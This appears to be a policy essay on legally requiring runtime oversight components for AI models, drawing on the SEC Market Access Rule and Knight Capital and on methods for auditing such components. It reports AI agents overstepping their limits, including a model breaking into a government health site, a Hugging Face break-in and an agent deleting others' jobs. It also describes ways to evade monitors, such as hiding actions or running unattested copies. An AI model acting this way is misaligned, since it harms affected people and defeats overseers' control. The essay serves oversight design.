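The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, ended naked access in November 2010 with Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which introduced the rule, gives the example of a faulty trading program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody noticed the fault for two minutes, 120,000 orders worth $720 million would go through.

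The rule itself, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), is less than two pages long. Its main requirements are:

- The broker must have controls "reasonably designed" to reject orders that exceed a pre-set credit or capital limit, fall outside appropriate limits on price or size, or look like duplicates. The controls have to be automatic, because they must act before the order reaches the exchange.
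- These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The broker may use another company's software, but not software from the customer it is checking, who would then be "policing itself".
- The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply.

Often one broker reaches the exchange through another, and the broker nearer the customer knows that customer better. The rule therefore lets the broker with market access hand over specific checks to the other broker by written contract, such as whether the customer is allowed to trade a particular security. The broker with access remains responsible for those checks, and it can't hand over the financial limits. JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access* reports that, under 2014 staff guidance, the broker that takes over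 a check must not be trading for its own account.

The SEC also had to decide how far the rule should reach. Some commenters wanted it to cover only naked access, but the SEC applied it to brokers' own trading too, because a faulty program is just as dangerous when the broker owns it. The rule as first proposed would have missed orders from non-broker customers on trading venues other than exchanges, so the SEC put the duty on the broker that runs the venue. Brokers that only forward already-checked orders from one venue to another are exempt from everything except looking for erroneous orders. An AI mandate raises much the same questions about internal deployment, cloud resellers and double filtering.

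### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, about a year after the rule's first compliance date, its systems sent millions of orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 small customer orders. The loss of more than $460 million nearly bankrupted Knight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

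The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a technician who missed one of eight servers when installing new software. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the setting that had once switched the old code on. Knight had also moved the function that signaled to the old code when an order was complete, and hadn't retested the code afterward. The server therefore kept buying and selling for customers whose orders it had already filled.

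Knight did have controls, but they failed in several ways:

- Most of its checks came before the router, the program that sent orders to the market. There was no adequate check between the router and the market.
- Its main risk monitor displayed positions for people to watch. The monitor raised no automatic alerts, couldn't stop an order, and lagged when trading was heavy.
- Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error. Nobody acted on them, because Knight hadn't designed them as alerts.
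- Staff had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. In one attempted repair they removed the new software from the seven healthy servers, which spread the fault to those as well.
- Knight's initial compliance assessment mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router failed. The chief executive then certified that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls complied.

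In October 2013 the SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, its first enforcement action under the rule.

The wording of the rule doesn't seem to have been the problem. By the SEC's reading, it already required a control just before orders reached the market, and comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it would probably have stopped the flood of orders. But Knight's staff had assessed the firm before the deadline and concluded that it complied. The penalty was less than 3 per cent of the loss, and the prospect of a fine probably wouldn't have made Knight careful when the prospect of ruin hadn't. Still, we can't tell from one accident how many others the rule prevented.

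AI companies have made similar mistakes. OpenAI's staff set aside an alert before the Hugging Face break-in, for example, and Anthropic overlooked contractor platforms. A mandate that required only that a component be present would have the same weakness as Knight's inventory of controls.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The biggest difference is that an exchange controls all access to its market, whereas anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model without going through a provider. The SEC could end naked access because every order had to enter the market under the identifier of a firm it regulated.

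A bad order is also much easier to define than a bad request to a model. If someone means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but enters 2 shares at $2,000, a program can catch the mistake by checking the market price. Detecting fraud and manipulation takes judgement, and the SEC said brokers may do that surveillance after the trade. Deciding whether a chemistry question is dangerous is more like detecting manipulation than checking a price, so an AI mandate would require automatic, advance judgements of a kind that the SEC lets brokers make afterwards.

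Brokers also bear the immediate financial risk of the orders they let through. If a model helps someone attack a hospital, most of the loss falls on the hospital and its patients, so the developer has less reason than Knight had to make its checks work. An AI regulator would probably need to inspect more closely than the SEC does while applying a less precise standard.

The precedent is therefore a better guide to who should control the checks than to what the checks should look for.

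### Developer, host or deployer

The developer knows the model best and can tune activation classifiers to it. It also learns about new attacks from all its customers, and there are few enough frontier developers for a regulator to inspect each one. But when another company runs the model, the developer may not see the traffic.

The host sees it and can stop it, which is why the SEC chose the operator of the trading venue in a similar case. But a host that offers hundreds of models may know little about any of them.

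The deployer knows the users and the purpose. A hospital, for example, can tell a nurse from a stranger, and if it runs the harness, it is in the best position to stop a tool call before the call takes effect. According to Mayer Brown (2025), FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, already expects brokers that use AI agents to consider measures such as monitoring what the agents can access, logging their actions and restricting their behaviour. But few small deployers could build a classifier for biological weapons, and a malicious deployer wouldn't want to.

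The law should probably make the host answerable for the component and require the developer to supply classifiers and repairs. The host could assign checks on users' identity or on tool calls to the deployer by written contract. When the work is split, each company may assume another is doing it, so the Market Access Rule keeps one firm responsible regardless of the contract's terms. Its bar on assigning checks to brokers that trade for their own account is also worth copying, because a deployer that is itself the user shouldn't be in charge of the checks on its own requests.

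### What should trigger the duty

Without a threshold, the duty would apply to a student with a small model on a laptop. Legislators have four main candidates:

| Trigger | Best argument for it | Best argument against it |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | It is a number, and the developer can estimate it before training starts | Small models can be dangerous too, and the threshold soon goes out of date |
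| Capability | It tracks the danger directly | Experts dispute the tests, and developers gain by not looking |
| Revenue or spending | It is stable and spares small firms | It misses small companies that run powerful models |
| Use | It fits the safeguard to the setting | Nobody can list all the uses of a general model in advance |

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, favour a threshold based on spending over one based on training computation. Their main evidence against computation is OpenAI's o1-mini, which outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and programming but almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 1047, a 2024 Californian bill. Models of this kind owe part of their performance to the time they spend reasoning about each question, which training computation doesn't measure. Training computation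 is also hard to define. Legislators would have to decide, for instance, whether to count failed training runs and the computation used to produce artificial training data.

They find use-based triggers even more burdensome. Under HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, a business might have had to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm would choose who saw the advertisement. Capability-based triggers instead give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, if finding one brings new duties.

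Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general AI. A company could try to avoid the threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and bank regulators already have ways of treating related companies as one, and with so few companies at the frontier, an evasion would be obvious. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more concerned that dangerous abilities could spread to models well behind the frontier, which a spending threshold would miss, and they concede that they have no very good answer to this.

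That concession matters more for a runtime component than for the transparency duties they discuss. A company that rents out somebody else's open model may spend almost nothing on research, yet a user blocked elsewhere might go there next. A mixed trigger would reduce the gap by covering developers according to their spending and hosts according to the capability of the models they run. The law could also presume that a model is dangerous until tests show otherwise, so that companies don't benefit from leaving it untested. Makers of harmless models would then have to pay for tests, so the regulator would need a cheap screening test for small models.

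### One duty per model or one per company

Applying the duty to each model suits the technology, because a classifier tuned to one model may work badly on another. It also lets an inspector ask precise questions about a specific product. But developers constantly retrain, combine and adjust their models, so lawyers would argue about when a changed model becomes a new one. Applying the duty to the company avoids that argument and also covers weaknesses that aren't specific to one model, such as an employee's ability to switch off the monitoring.

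Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a way around the problem for documents that describe how a model should behave. The developer may decide what counts as a separate model, provided that an up-to-date document covers each one it offers to the public. The same wording would work for a component if the rule also covered models that only the developer's staff can use and required the developer to report results separately for each access path. Otherwise, a good average could hide a path with no component.

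### Rules, principles and minimum performance

The duty could be written as a specific rule, such as "run a classifier on every output", or as a broad principle, such as "prevent serious misuse". According to *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), rules give companies more certainty about what to do and are easier and cheaper to enforce than principles, but they go out of date sooner and encourage box-ticking.

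They recommend starting mainly with principles, under close supervision, and adding rules as knowledge improves. They base this on several assumptions, including that safety practices are still immature and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. They acknowledge that people who reject these assumptions may prefer more rules. Practices for classifiers against biological weapons have matured a good deal since 2024, so the case for rules is stronger there than for monitors that watch an agent's conduct.

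The Market Access Rule sets a rule that a check must happen before the trade and under the broker's control, and a principle that the check must be "reasonably designed." An AI mandate could likewise set a rule for the gate, which engineers can verify, and a principle for the classifier that acts as judge, perhaps with a minimum level of performance.

The SEC set no such minimum and left brokers to choose their own limits. The argument for setting a figure in AI is that a vague standard might let the weakest safeguards pass as "reasonable", since FAR.AI found a wide gap between companies' safeguards. The argument against is that companies will build their components to pass the test. A component that refuses almost everything would also meet a minimum for recall alone, so the law would need to limit wrongful refusals too, as China's test does.

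The size of the test matters as well. Suppose the law requires 95 per cent recall and the regulator tests the component with 200 dangerous requests. A component whose true recall is 93 per cent would pass about one time in six. With 2,000 requests it would almost never pass, but writing 2,000 realistic requests about biological weapons, and keeping them secret, would take a lot of work.

### Exemptions and updates

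The break-ins during testing in 2026 are a strong reason to keep any research exemption narrow. They outweigh the case for a broad one, which is that a university laboratory can't study how models fail if a filter blocks every failure, and may not be able to wait months for a permit. The SEC's treatment of forwarding brokers is a useful pattern because it removed the checks that served no purpose in their case and kept the one that did. Anthropic's new classifier for hacking tests similarly allows the exercise but blocks an escape.

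A law also has to cover new attacks and new dangers as they appear. The Market Access Rule has partly done this by requiring brokers to comply with all "regulatory requirements" for market access, so their duties change whenever those requirements do. The rule is still a topic in FINRA's 2026 oversight report, according to ACA Group's *FINRA Releases 2026 Oversight Report Highlighting AI, Cybersecurity, and Compliance Risks*.

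An AI statute could similarly refer to a list that a regulator keeps up to date. But a list of forbidden subjects is riskier to delegate than a list of trading rules, because officials could extend it to political speech without a vote. It would be safer for the legislature to name the dangers in the statute and let the regulator revise only the tests and error rates, though a new kind of danger would then have to wait for an amendment.

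### Reporting without blocking

A lighter duty would require models to report their use and leave the blocking to others. Jasper proposes this in *“In-Flight Transponder” Code*, a short undated paper hosted on the website of Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, and compares it to the transponder that broadcasts an aircraft's identity during flight. Each model would carry a unique identifier in its code. While in use, it would send messages about its usage, status and decisions to a central server throughout the day. Regulators could run their own server and watch in real time instead of relying on companies' self-assessments. Jasper is mainly concerned with high-risk uses such as lending, health care and criminal justice.

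The proposal would give regulators an independent count of how much each model is used and where, which they now lack. They could compare that count with a component's own records and look for paths that the component missed. But a report doesn't stop anything, and Knight's 97 e-mails achieved little because nobody had the job of acting on them. A central record of people's conversations with AI would also seriously threaten privacy, so the reports would have to leave out most of the content, which is the part that reveals misuse. And anyone who downloads an open model can delete the code that sends the reports.

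Jasper cites FINRA's oversight of stock trades as a parallel, but the experience there is only partly encouraging. According to ACA Group, brokers' reports to the Consolidated Audit Trail, the central record of US stock orders, are still sometimes incomplete, inaccurate or late.

### An illustrative clause

The following text is an illustration. It comes from no law or bill, and its figures are placeholders.

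> (1) This clause applies to any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, and to any company that sells access to a covered model running on computers it owns or rents. (2) A covered model is one that could give serious help with a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon or a major cyberattack. The regulator will presume that a model is covered until tests show otherwise. (3) Whenever such a company runs a covered model, it must pass every request, answer and tool call through a separate component that can stop each one before it takes effect. If the component fails, the company must hold whatever the component has not checked. (4) The component must be reasonably designed to stop the model from giving such help or acting outside the written limits of its task. It must meet the limits on missed dangers and wrongful refusals that the regulator publishes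 each year. (5) The company must control the component. It may assign particular checks, by written contract, to a company that knows the users better, but it remains responsible. It may not assign to users the checks on their own requests. (6) For research, testing or vetted users, a named manager may turn off blocking on a stated subject for up to 90 days. The company must still keep its records and enforce the limits of the task.

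A chat product is the easiest case because one company usually develops, hosts and deploys the model. Even here, the words "before they take effect" are a problem if the service displays answers word by word. A court might decide that a partly displayed answer has already taken effect, and every user would then have to wait for the whole answer. The drafter could allow services to display text while the component is still checking it, and keep the stricter wording for tool calls.

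**A cloud reseller** that runs the model on its own machines is a host, so it carries the duty. But the developer may prefer to operate the component on the reseller's machines and keep its classifiers secret, which paragraph 5 would forbid. The clause should let the two companies agree in writing that the developer will carry the duty, with the reseller responsible if they make no such agreement. A user could also split a suspicious project between the reseller and the developer's own service. The SEC addressed a similar problem with credit by letting a broker divide a customer's $1 million limit into $200,000 at each of five venues. Suspicion can't be divided that way, so the companies would have to share information about users, which the clause doesn't provide for.

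**An internal research agent** at a large developer falls under the clause because paragraph 3 applies whenever the company runs a covered model. A manager could turn off the cyber classifier for a hacking exercise, but the company would still have to write down the limits of the exercise and enforce them. This requirement would have applied to the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The clause would not have specified how OpenAI's staff should respond to their alert of 27 June, so it also needs a rule like OpenAI's new one, under which staff pause the work unless they can quickly show that an alert is false. The clause also would not cover a start-up that spent $900 million a year on research and sold no access to its models.

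**A downloaded model** is covered only if a company sells access to it. A person who runs it at home has no duty, and neither does a hospital that runs it on its own servers for its own staff. Extending the clause to them would burden the hospital and do little about the person at home, whom no inspector could find. Under the clause, a developer below the spending threshold must build and maintain a component if it offers its model as a service, but has no duty if it only publishes the weights. To avoid rewarding publication, the legislature would need a separate rule for release, such as a limit on how much dangerous help the model can give after realistic retraining.

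## How could a regulator check that the component is running?

A company that claims to comply is claiming that the component exists, that it performs as well as the company states, and that all traffic passes through it. A single demonstration can show that the component exists, but checking its performance requires a sample. Coverage is the hardest to prove from outside, because an outsider can't check for traffic that bypasses the component on a path they don't know about. Anthropic's classifiers blocked nothing on its contractors' platforms for almost a year, but a tester with an ordinary customer account would have found them working normally throughout.

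| Method | Existence | Performance | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | The company's word, which an expert can check for consistency | The company's own test results | The company's own list of paths |
| Test requests | Good evidence on each path tested | Good evidence for requests like those tested | Only paths open to testers |
| Log inspection | Good evidence if the logs are genuine | A reviewer can reread a sample | Partial, by comparison with server records |
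| Attestation | Strong evidence for one machine | None | Only machines that attest |
| Evaluators inside the company | Good evidence | Good evidence, given enough time | The best chance of finding an unlisted path |

### Reading the documents

The cheapest method is to read the company's documents and question its staff. METR did this when it reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, using internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees.

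An expert reader can find serious faults this way. METR (2026) judged in May that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI that automates research. Part of the evidence was a survey about the use of Anthropic's models. METR thought the survey revealed little about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and framing.

But the reader depends on what the company knows about itself. The February report did not consider the contractor platforms, so readers had no reason to ask about them. A regulator could require a signed list of every access path, with the component's version and settings on each. The list might still be incomplete, but the regulator could punish omissions, which would give the manager who signed it a reason to look for forgotten paths. A signature isn't enough on its own, since Knight Capital's chief executive also signed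 a certificate.

### Sending test requests

A regulator can also open ordinary accounts and send requests that the component should block. The accounts must look like any other customer's, or the company could apply stricter settings to them. Volkswagen did something similar when it programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them.

But a tester can't tell from a safe answer whether the model or the monitor made it safe. The model behind ChatGPT agent handled most of OpenAI's challenging biology prompts safely without its monitor, so a tester who sent them would have seen mostly safe answers even if OpenAI had switched the monitor off. This is a problem only if the law requires the component itself rather than a safe result.

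Antivirus makers agreed on a harmless file that all their products flag, so that customers can check that the scanner is on. AI companies could similarly agree on a harmless phrase that every component must block. The model itself wouldn't normally refuse the phrase, so a block would suggest that the component was running. This test wouldn't measure how well the component decides what else to block, and a dishonest company could program something other than the component to block the phrase.

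Measuring performance takes many realistic requests. Suppose the regulator sends 3,000 independent requests and the component misses none. If its true miss rate is *m*, the chance of that result is (1 − *m*)^3,000, which equals 5 per cent when *m* is about 0.1 per cent. A higher miss rate would make the result even less likely, so 0.1 per cent is called the 95 per cent upper bound on the miss rate. With no misses, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of requests, so 300 requests would give a bound of about 1 per cent. One miss in 3,000 raises the bound to about 0.16 per cent.

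Few current components would do this well on hard requests. We would expect a component with 95 per cent recall to miss about 150 in 3,000, and the regulator could then estimate its miss rate at roughly 4 to 6 per cent.

Either way, the estimate holds only for requests like those tested:

- If the 3,000 requests are ten rewordings of 300 questions, they may carry little more information than 300 requests.
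- Attackers don't pick requests at random. They look for the ones most likely to get through, and a universal jailbreak would make the average miss rate irrelevant.
- Clean results from the chat product reveal nothing about a cloud reseller. If the regulator divides 3,000 requests equally among ten paths, the bound for each path is 1 per cent.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that evaluation results reveal much beyond the settings tested.

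Discovering that a known path has no component takes far fewer requests. A component with 95 per cent recall would miss five independent requests in a row about once in three million tries, so five straight misses almost certainly mean that it is absent or broken. But the regulator can test only the paths it can use, and it can't send requests as an employee, a contractor or a training run.

### Comparing the logs with the servers

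The component's log records what the component inspected and decided, but not requests that never reached it. An inspector therefore needs a separate count of the model's use, such as a count from the servers' own records. If the servers produced 10 billion answers in a month and the component logged 9.7 billion, the company would have to explain the other 300 million.

This comparison might have revealed the gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms. The classifiers recorded no flags there, but other records presumably showed the computing power that the exchanges used.

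The company keeps both sets of records, so a dishonest company could alter both. Later changes can be made detectable if the company adds to each entry a digital fingerprint of the previous entry and sends the newest fingerprint to the regulator every day. Altering an old entry would change all the later fingerprints, so they would no longer match the regulator's copies. This doesn't reveal entries that the company never wrote. If the company doesn't keep a customer's data, the inspector can count requests and verdicts but can't reread the text to check whether a verdict was right.

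### Attestation by secure hardware

Attestation replaces some of the trust in the company with trust in a chip manufacturer. It works as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip and issues a certificate with which anyone can check the chip's signatures.
2. As the machine starts, it computes a fingerprint of each piece of software before running it. The fingerprint is a short number that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip stores it where later software can't overwrite it.
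3. The inspector sends the machine a new random number.
4. The chip signs the random number together with the fingerprints.
5. The inspector checks the signature against the certificate, and the fingerprints against those of the approved software. The random number shows that the reply is fresh and not a copy of last month's.

A company can also encrypt the model's weights and release the key only to machines with approved fingerprints. Customers' software can run the same check and refuse to send a request to a machine that fails. Apple's phones do this before they send private data to Apple's AI servers, although the purpose there is privacy.

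Attestation is weakest on coverage because each attestation describes only one machine. A company could honestly attest a thousand servers and run a second copy of the model, without the component, on a server the inspector doesn't know about. To rule this out, the inspector would need a full count of the company's processors, including rented ones, and a record of what each was doing. If a company had 100,000 processors and attested 98 per cent of them, the other 2,000 could still run a large service.

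Attestation also doesn't show whether the component works well. A classifier can pass attestation even if its threshold is so high that it never flags anything. The fingerprint must therefore cover the settings, and somebody must test that exact version. An inspector has to read the surrounding code too, because a component can run on the same machine as the model without receiving the model's messages. Every patch changes the fingerprint, so the regulator should probably let companies register urgent repairs immediately and test them afterwards.

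The company under inspection could also physically tamper with the machine, since it usually owns it or rents it from a partner. These protections work better against hostile software than against someone who can open the server.

Fingerprints and signatures add little overhead. Most of the overhead comes from encrypting data as it moves between processors, and it varies with the model, the length of the answers and the number of chips sharing the work. A legislature would want measurements from a frontier-scale service before requiring attestation everywhere.

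### Evaluators inside the company

People who can read the code and talk to staff have the best chance of finding a path that nobody listed. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, a researcher from METR and another from Redwood examined OpenAI's internal monitoring system. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. A tester with only a customer account would have been very unlikely to find that vulnerability.

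OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. The evaluators had also agreed not to disclose independently what OpenAI removed.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in outside evaluators with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Anthropic has come closer to doing it. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR staff desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may object publicly to any redaction.

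METR doesn't get customer data, so it probably can't check the component's verdicts by rereading customers' conversations, but it should be better placed to look for gaps in internal use. METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Anthropic also has a middle tier, whose members may publish without its approval, and a lower tier, whose members need its permission to publish.

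OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it plans to examine whether models try to subvert their controls and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts.
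- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

None of these projects tests whether all traffic passes through an oversight component. METR and OpenAI have preliminarily agreed on a broader assessment of the company's monitors but have not agreed on its scope. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the projects but objects that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, and that the access falls well short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

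Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction, because an unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity at Hugging Face. If Transluce found a problem with such a model, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but not the public. But it can publish which access requests OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions.

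Access to staff may matter as much as access to code, since an employee may know about an undocumented path. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that OpenAI approves in advance which employees some assessors may speak to, and that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

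Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

Evaluators also need time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that those who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's. Mother Jones' publisher has sued OpenAI.

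### California's rules for auditors

These arrangements are voluntary, and the companies can end or decline to renew them. California enacted two laws on 9 September 2026 that start to regulate the auditors, but neither requires an AI company to hire one.

SB 813 creates "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state designates as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems. The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria. Under the law's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider each applicant's technical skill, conflicts of interest and freedom from the client's control. The organisations must report every year on their methods and funding. A company that hires one gets no immunity, but an audit that followed the standards counts as relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm.

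An earlier version of the law would have set up a seven-member commission to write safety standards for AI systems. The state's Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people couldn't have the expertise for every industry, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The final law instead relies on working groups that must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

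AB 1405 sets up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may check the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. That would probably include checking whether a developer runs the classifiers promised in its SB 53 framework. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) requires the auditor to report any material gaps in the evidence or access it received. If internal traffic was within the audit's scope, an auditor who never saw it would therefore have to say so. But the report goes to the client, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

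The agency estimated in 2025 that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year and grants the auditor access to all reasonably necessary materials, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A federal discussion draft from June 2026 would have required audits twice a year by licensed verification organisations.

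### Auditors who depend on their clients

An auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. For example, Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture, which it named as its first embedded evaluator, for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

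An evaluator that refuses payment from an AI company still depends on the company for access. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, but that companies have provided access and free use of their models. A company that disliked a report could withhold that access next time. Transluce also takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant further access.

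California's laws address the most obvious conflicts of interest. Under SB 813, a verification organisation may charge market rates but can't accept a fee that depends on its findings. Under AB 1405, auditors can't evaluate their own work, and nobody may audit a former employer's system within 12 months of holding a job with material responsibility for it. The rule on future jobs is weaker. An earlier version barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit, but the final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so they could still hope for an offer soon after it ends.

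A stronger remedy is to make the auditor's income independent of any one client. In a June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic suggests using government money or a pool of funds, and giving evaluators the right to publish nearly everything except confidential details. A pool financed by a levy on developers would work well if the regulator also assigned the auditors, because a company couldn't then reward a lenient one with more work. The auditors would still need a legal right of access like the one in Illinois, or the company could exclude them.

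Strict rules would also reduce an already small supply of auditors. In a letter opposing AB 1405, business groups described the AI auditing sector as "virtually non-existent", lacking settled procedures and enough resources for complex audits. These groups have an interest in saying so, but Ziosi also thinks California needs to strengthen its capacity for assessment. Many of the people who best understand these systems have worked for the companies that build them, so a ban on all past ties could exclude the auditors most likely to find a path the component doesn't cover.

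## Should such components be required?

Even if auditors could check a component perfectly, a law requiring one would be worthwhile only if it achieved more than companies already do by choice. Anthropic and OpenAI both run classifiers on their products, although no American or European statute requires them by name. A mandate would therefore help only by strengthening safeguards at companies where they are weak, covering access paths that the leading companies leave uncovered, or preserving safeguards that a company would otherwise drop.

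Suppose that components installed voluntarily cover 60 per cent of harmful use and a mandate would raise this to 80. If the components detect and block 95 per cent of the harmful use they cover, but half of the blocked attempts succeed elsewhere, the mandate would raise the share of harm prevented from 28.5 to 38 per cent. The benefit of the mandate would be this 9.5-point increase. Opponents should likewise count only the refusals and costs that the mandate would add.

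Hardly anyone has argued about this specific mandate, so most of the arguments below come from debates about AI regulation in general, incident reporting or copyright filters. Some apply to runtime components better than others.

### Arguments for a requirement

In June 2026 a prototype OpenAI model broke into part of an Australian government health website that held private files. According to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026), OpenAI didn't alert the government until September, when it wrote to a general inbox that staff check once a day. The government had no say in how carefully OpenAI ran its experiment. Australia's ministers now want mandatory safeguards. The economic argument for them is that a company that bears only part of the harm it causes will spend too little on preventing it.

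Courts could correct the company's incentive by making it pay for the damage, without a law requiring the component. But it may be hard to prove which model did the damage, and the damage may exceed what the company owns. A law that covered only customer products would not have applied in the Australian case, because the model was in training.

Competition can make the problem worse, because a careful company loses business to a careless one if its safeguards cost money and annoy customers. A common rule removes that disadvantage. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, Fist, Khan and colleagues include among their tests for any intervention that it should not systematically disadvantage more cautious developers.

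Developers have more to gain from skipping oversight when it takes more resources or time. Anthropic's weapons classifiers now probably use less than 1 per cent of the computation needed to run the model, so a rival gains little by leaving them out. Monitoring agents takes more resources, and pausing a training run to investigate an alert takes time that a rival can use. The competition argument therefore better justifies a duty to monitor agents and internal work than a duty to screen chemistry questions.

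Supporters of regulation also point out that a company can take back a voluntary promise. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its main safety commitments, and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The example is stronger because Anthropic had been among the companies most willing to make such promises.

However, the pledge was about pausing, and Anthropic has since added classifiers and monitoring. A company may well keep an easy safeguard after abandoning a demanding one. Legislatures also back down, as the EU did when it postponed its high-risk duties. But a legislature has to do so by a public vote, and while a law is in force, a company's competitors can't gain an advantage by dropping the safeguard first.

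A different argument is that testers can't know every risk before release. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, argue that many risks depend on context and appear only once people use a model, partly because other companies adapt it in ways its developer didn't foresee. They distinguish a known unknown, such as how a model will behave in a hospital, from an unknown unknown, such as an ability nobody thought to test for. If they are right, some oversight has to continue after release.

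They use this premise to argue for incident reporting, not for a runtime component, and it does fit reporting better. A classifier looks for dangers its designers have described, so it can help with a known unknown but will probably miss an unknown unknown. The component's record helps in that case, because an investigator can search old traffic once somebody has recognised the new danger.

Records also help establish who was responsible. Anthropic couldn't confirm why one of its agents had deleted other people's computing jobs, because it had no log to examine. A victim seeking compensation would face the same difficulty. The usual objection is that a record of everything people ask an AI model is itself dangerous to keep, which the legal sections below discuss.

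### Arguments against

A component that provides oversight in name only can make people less careful. Manheim and Homewood worry about human supervisors who only appear to supervise, and software could have the same problem. Mavračić, in *Governing AI that actually listens*, describes organisations whose dashboards show "all systems green" while agents elsewhere do things the dashboard can't detect. A legal mandate could make this worse, since customers might take compliance as proof of safety and a company might cite it in court.

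The objection that a mandate would create false assurance is serious against a law that requires only the component's presence. It is much weaker against a law that makes companies publish coverage and error rates for each access path, because a customer could then learn, for example, that a certified component misses one dangerous request in ten. Voluntary components can also create false assurance, and companies currently choose which of their figures to publish.

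Others object that the technology is too young to write into law. Ziosi and her co-authors describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench ineffective policies and acting late may leave society exposed. Anthropic's history supports the first concern. A law written in early 2025 around its separate input and output classifiers would have required a design that the company found reasons to replace within a year.

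A badly written law could exclude a rival design such as Mavračić's. He runs a company, Symbiotic Dynamics, and wants each agent to carry its own executable rules, because he thinks central platforms can't keep up when one agent starts ten more. In his example, a device that monitors a patient's glucose at 2 a.m. checks the rules itself, withholds a risky dose of insulin and alerts a clinician. A law that required the check to run on a central server would rule this out, and it could hurt the patient if it also required the device to fail closed whenever it lost its connection.

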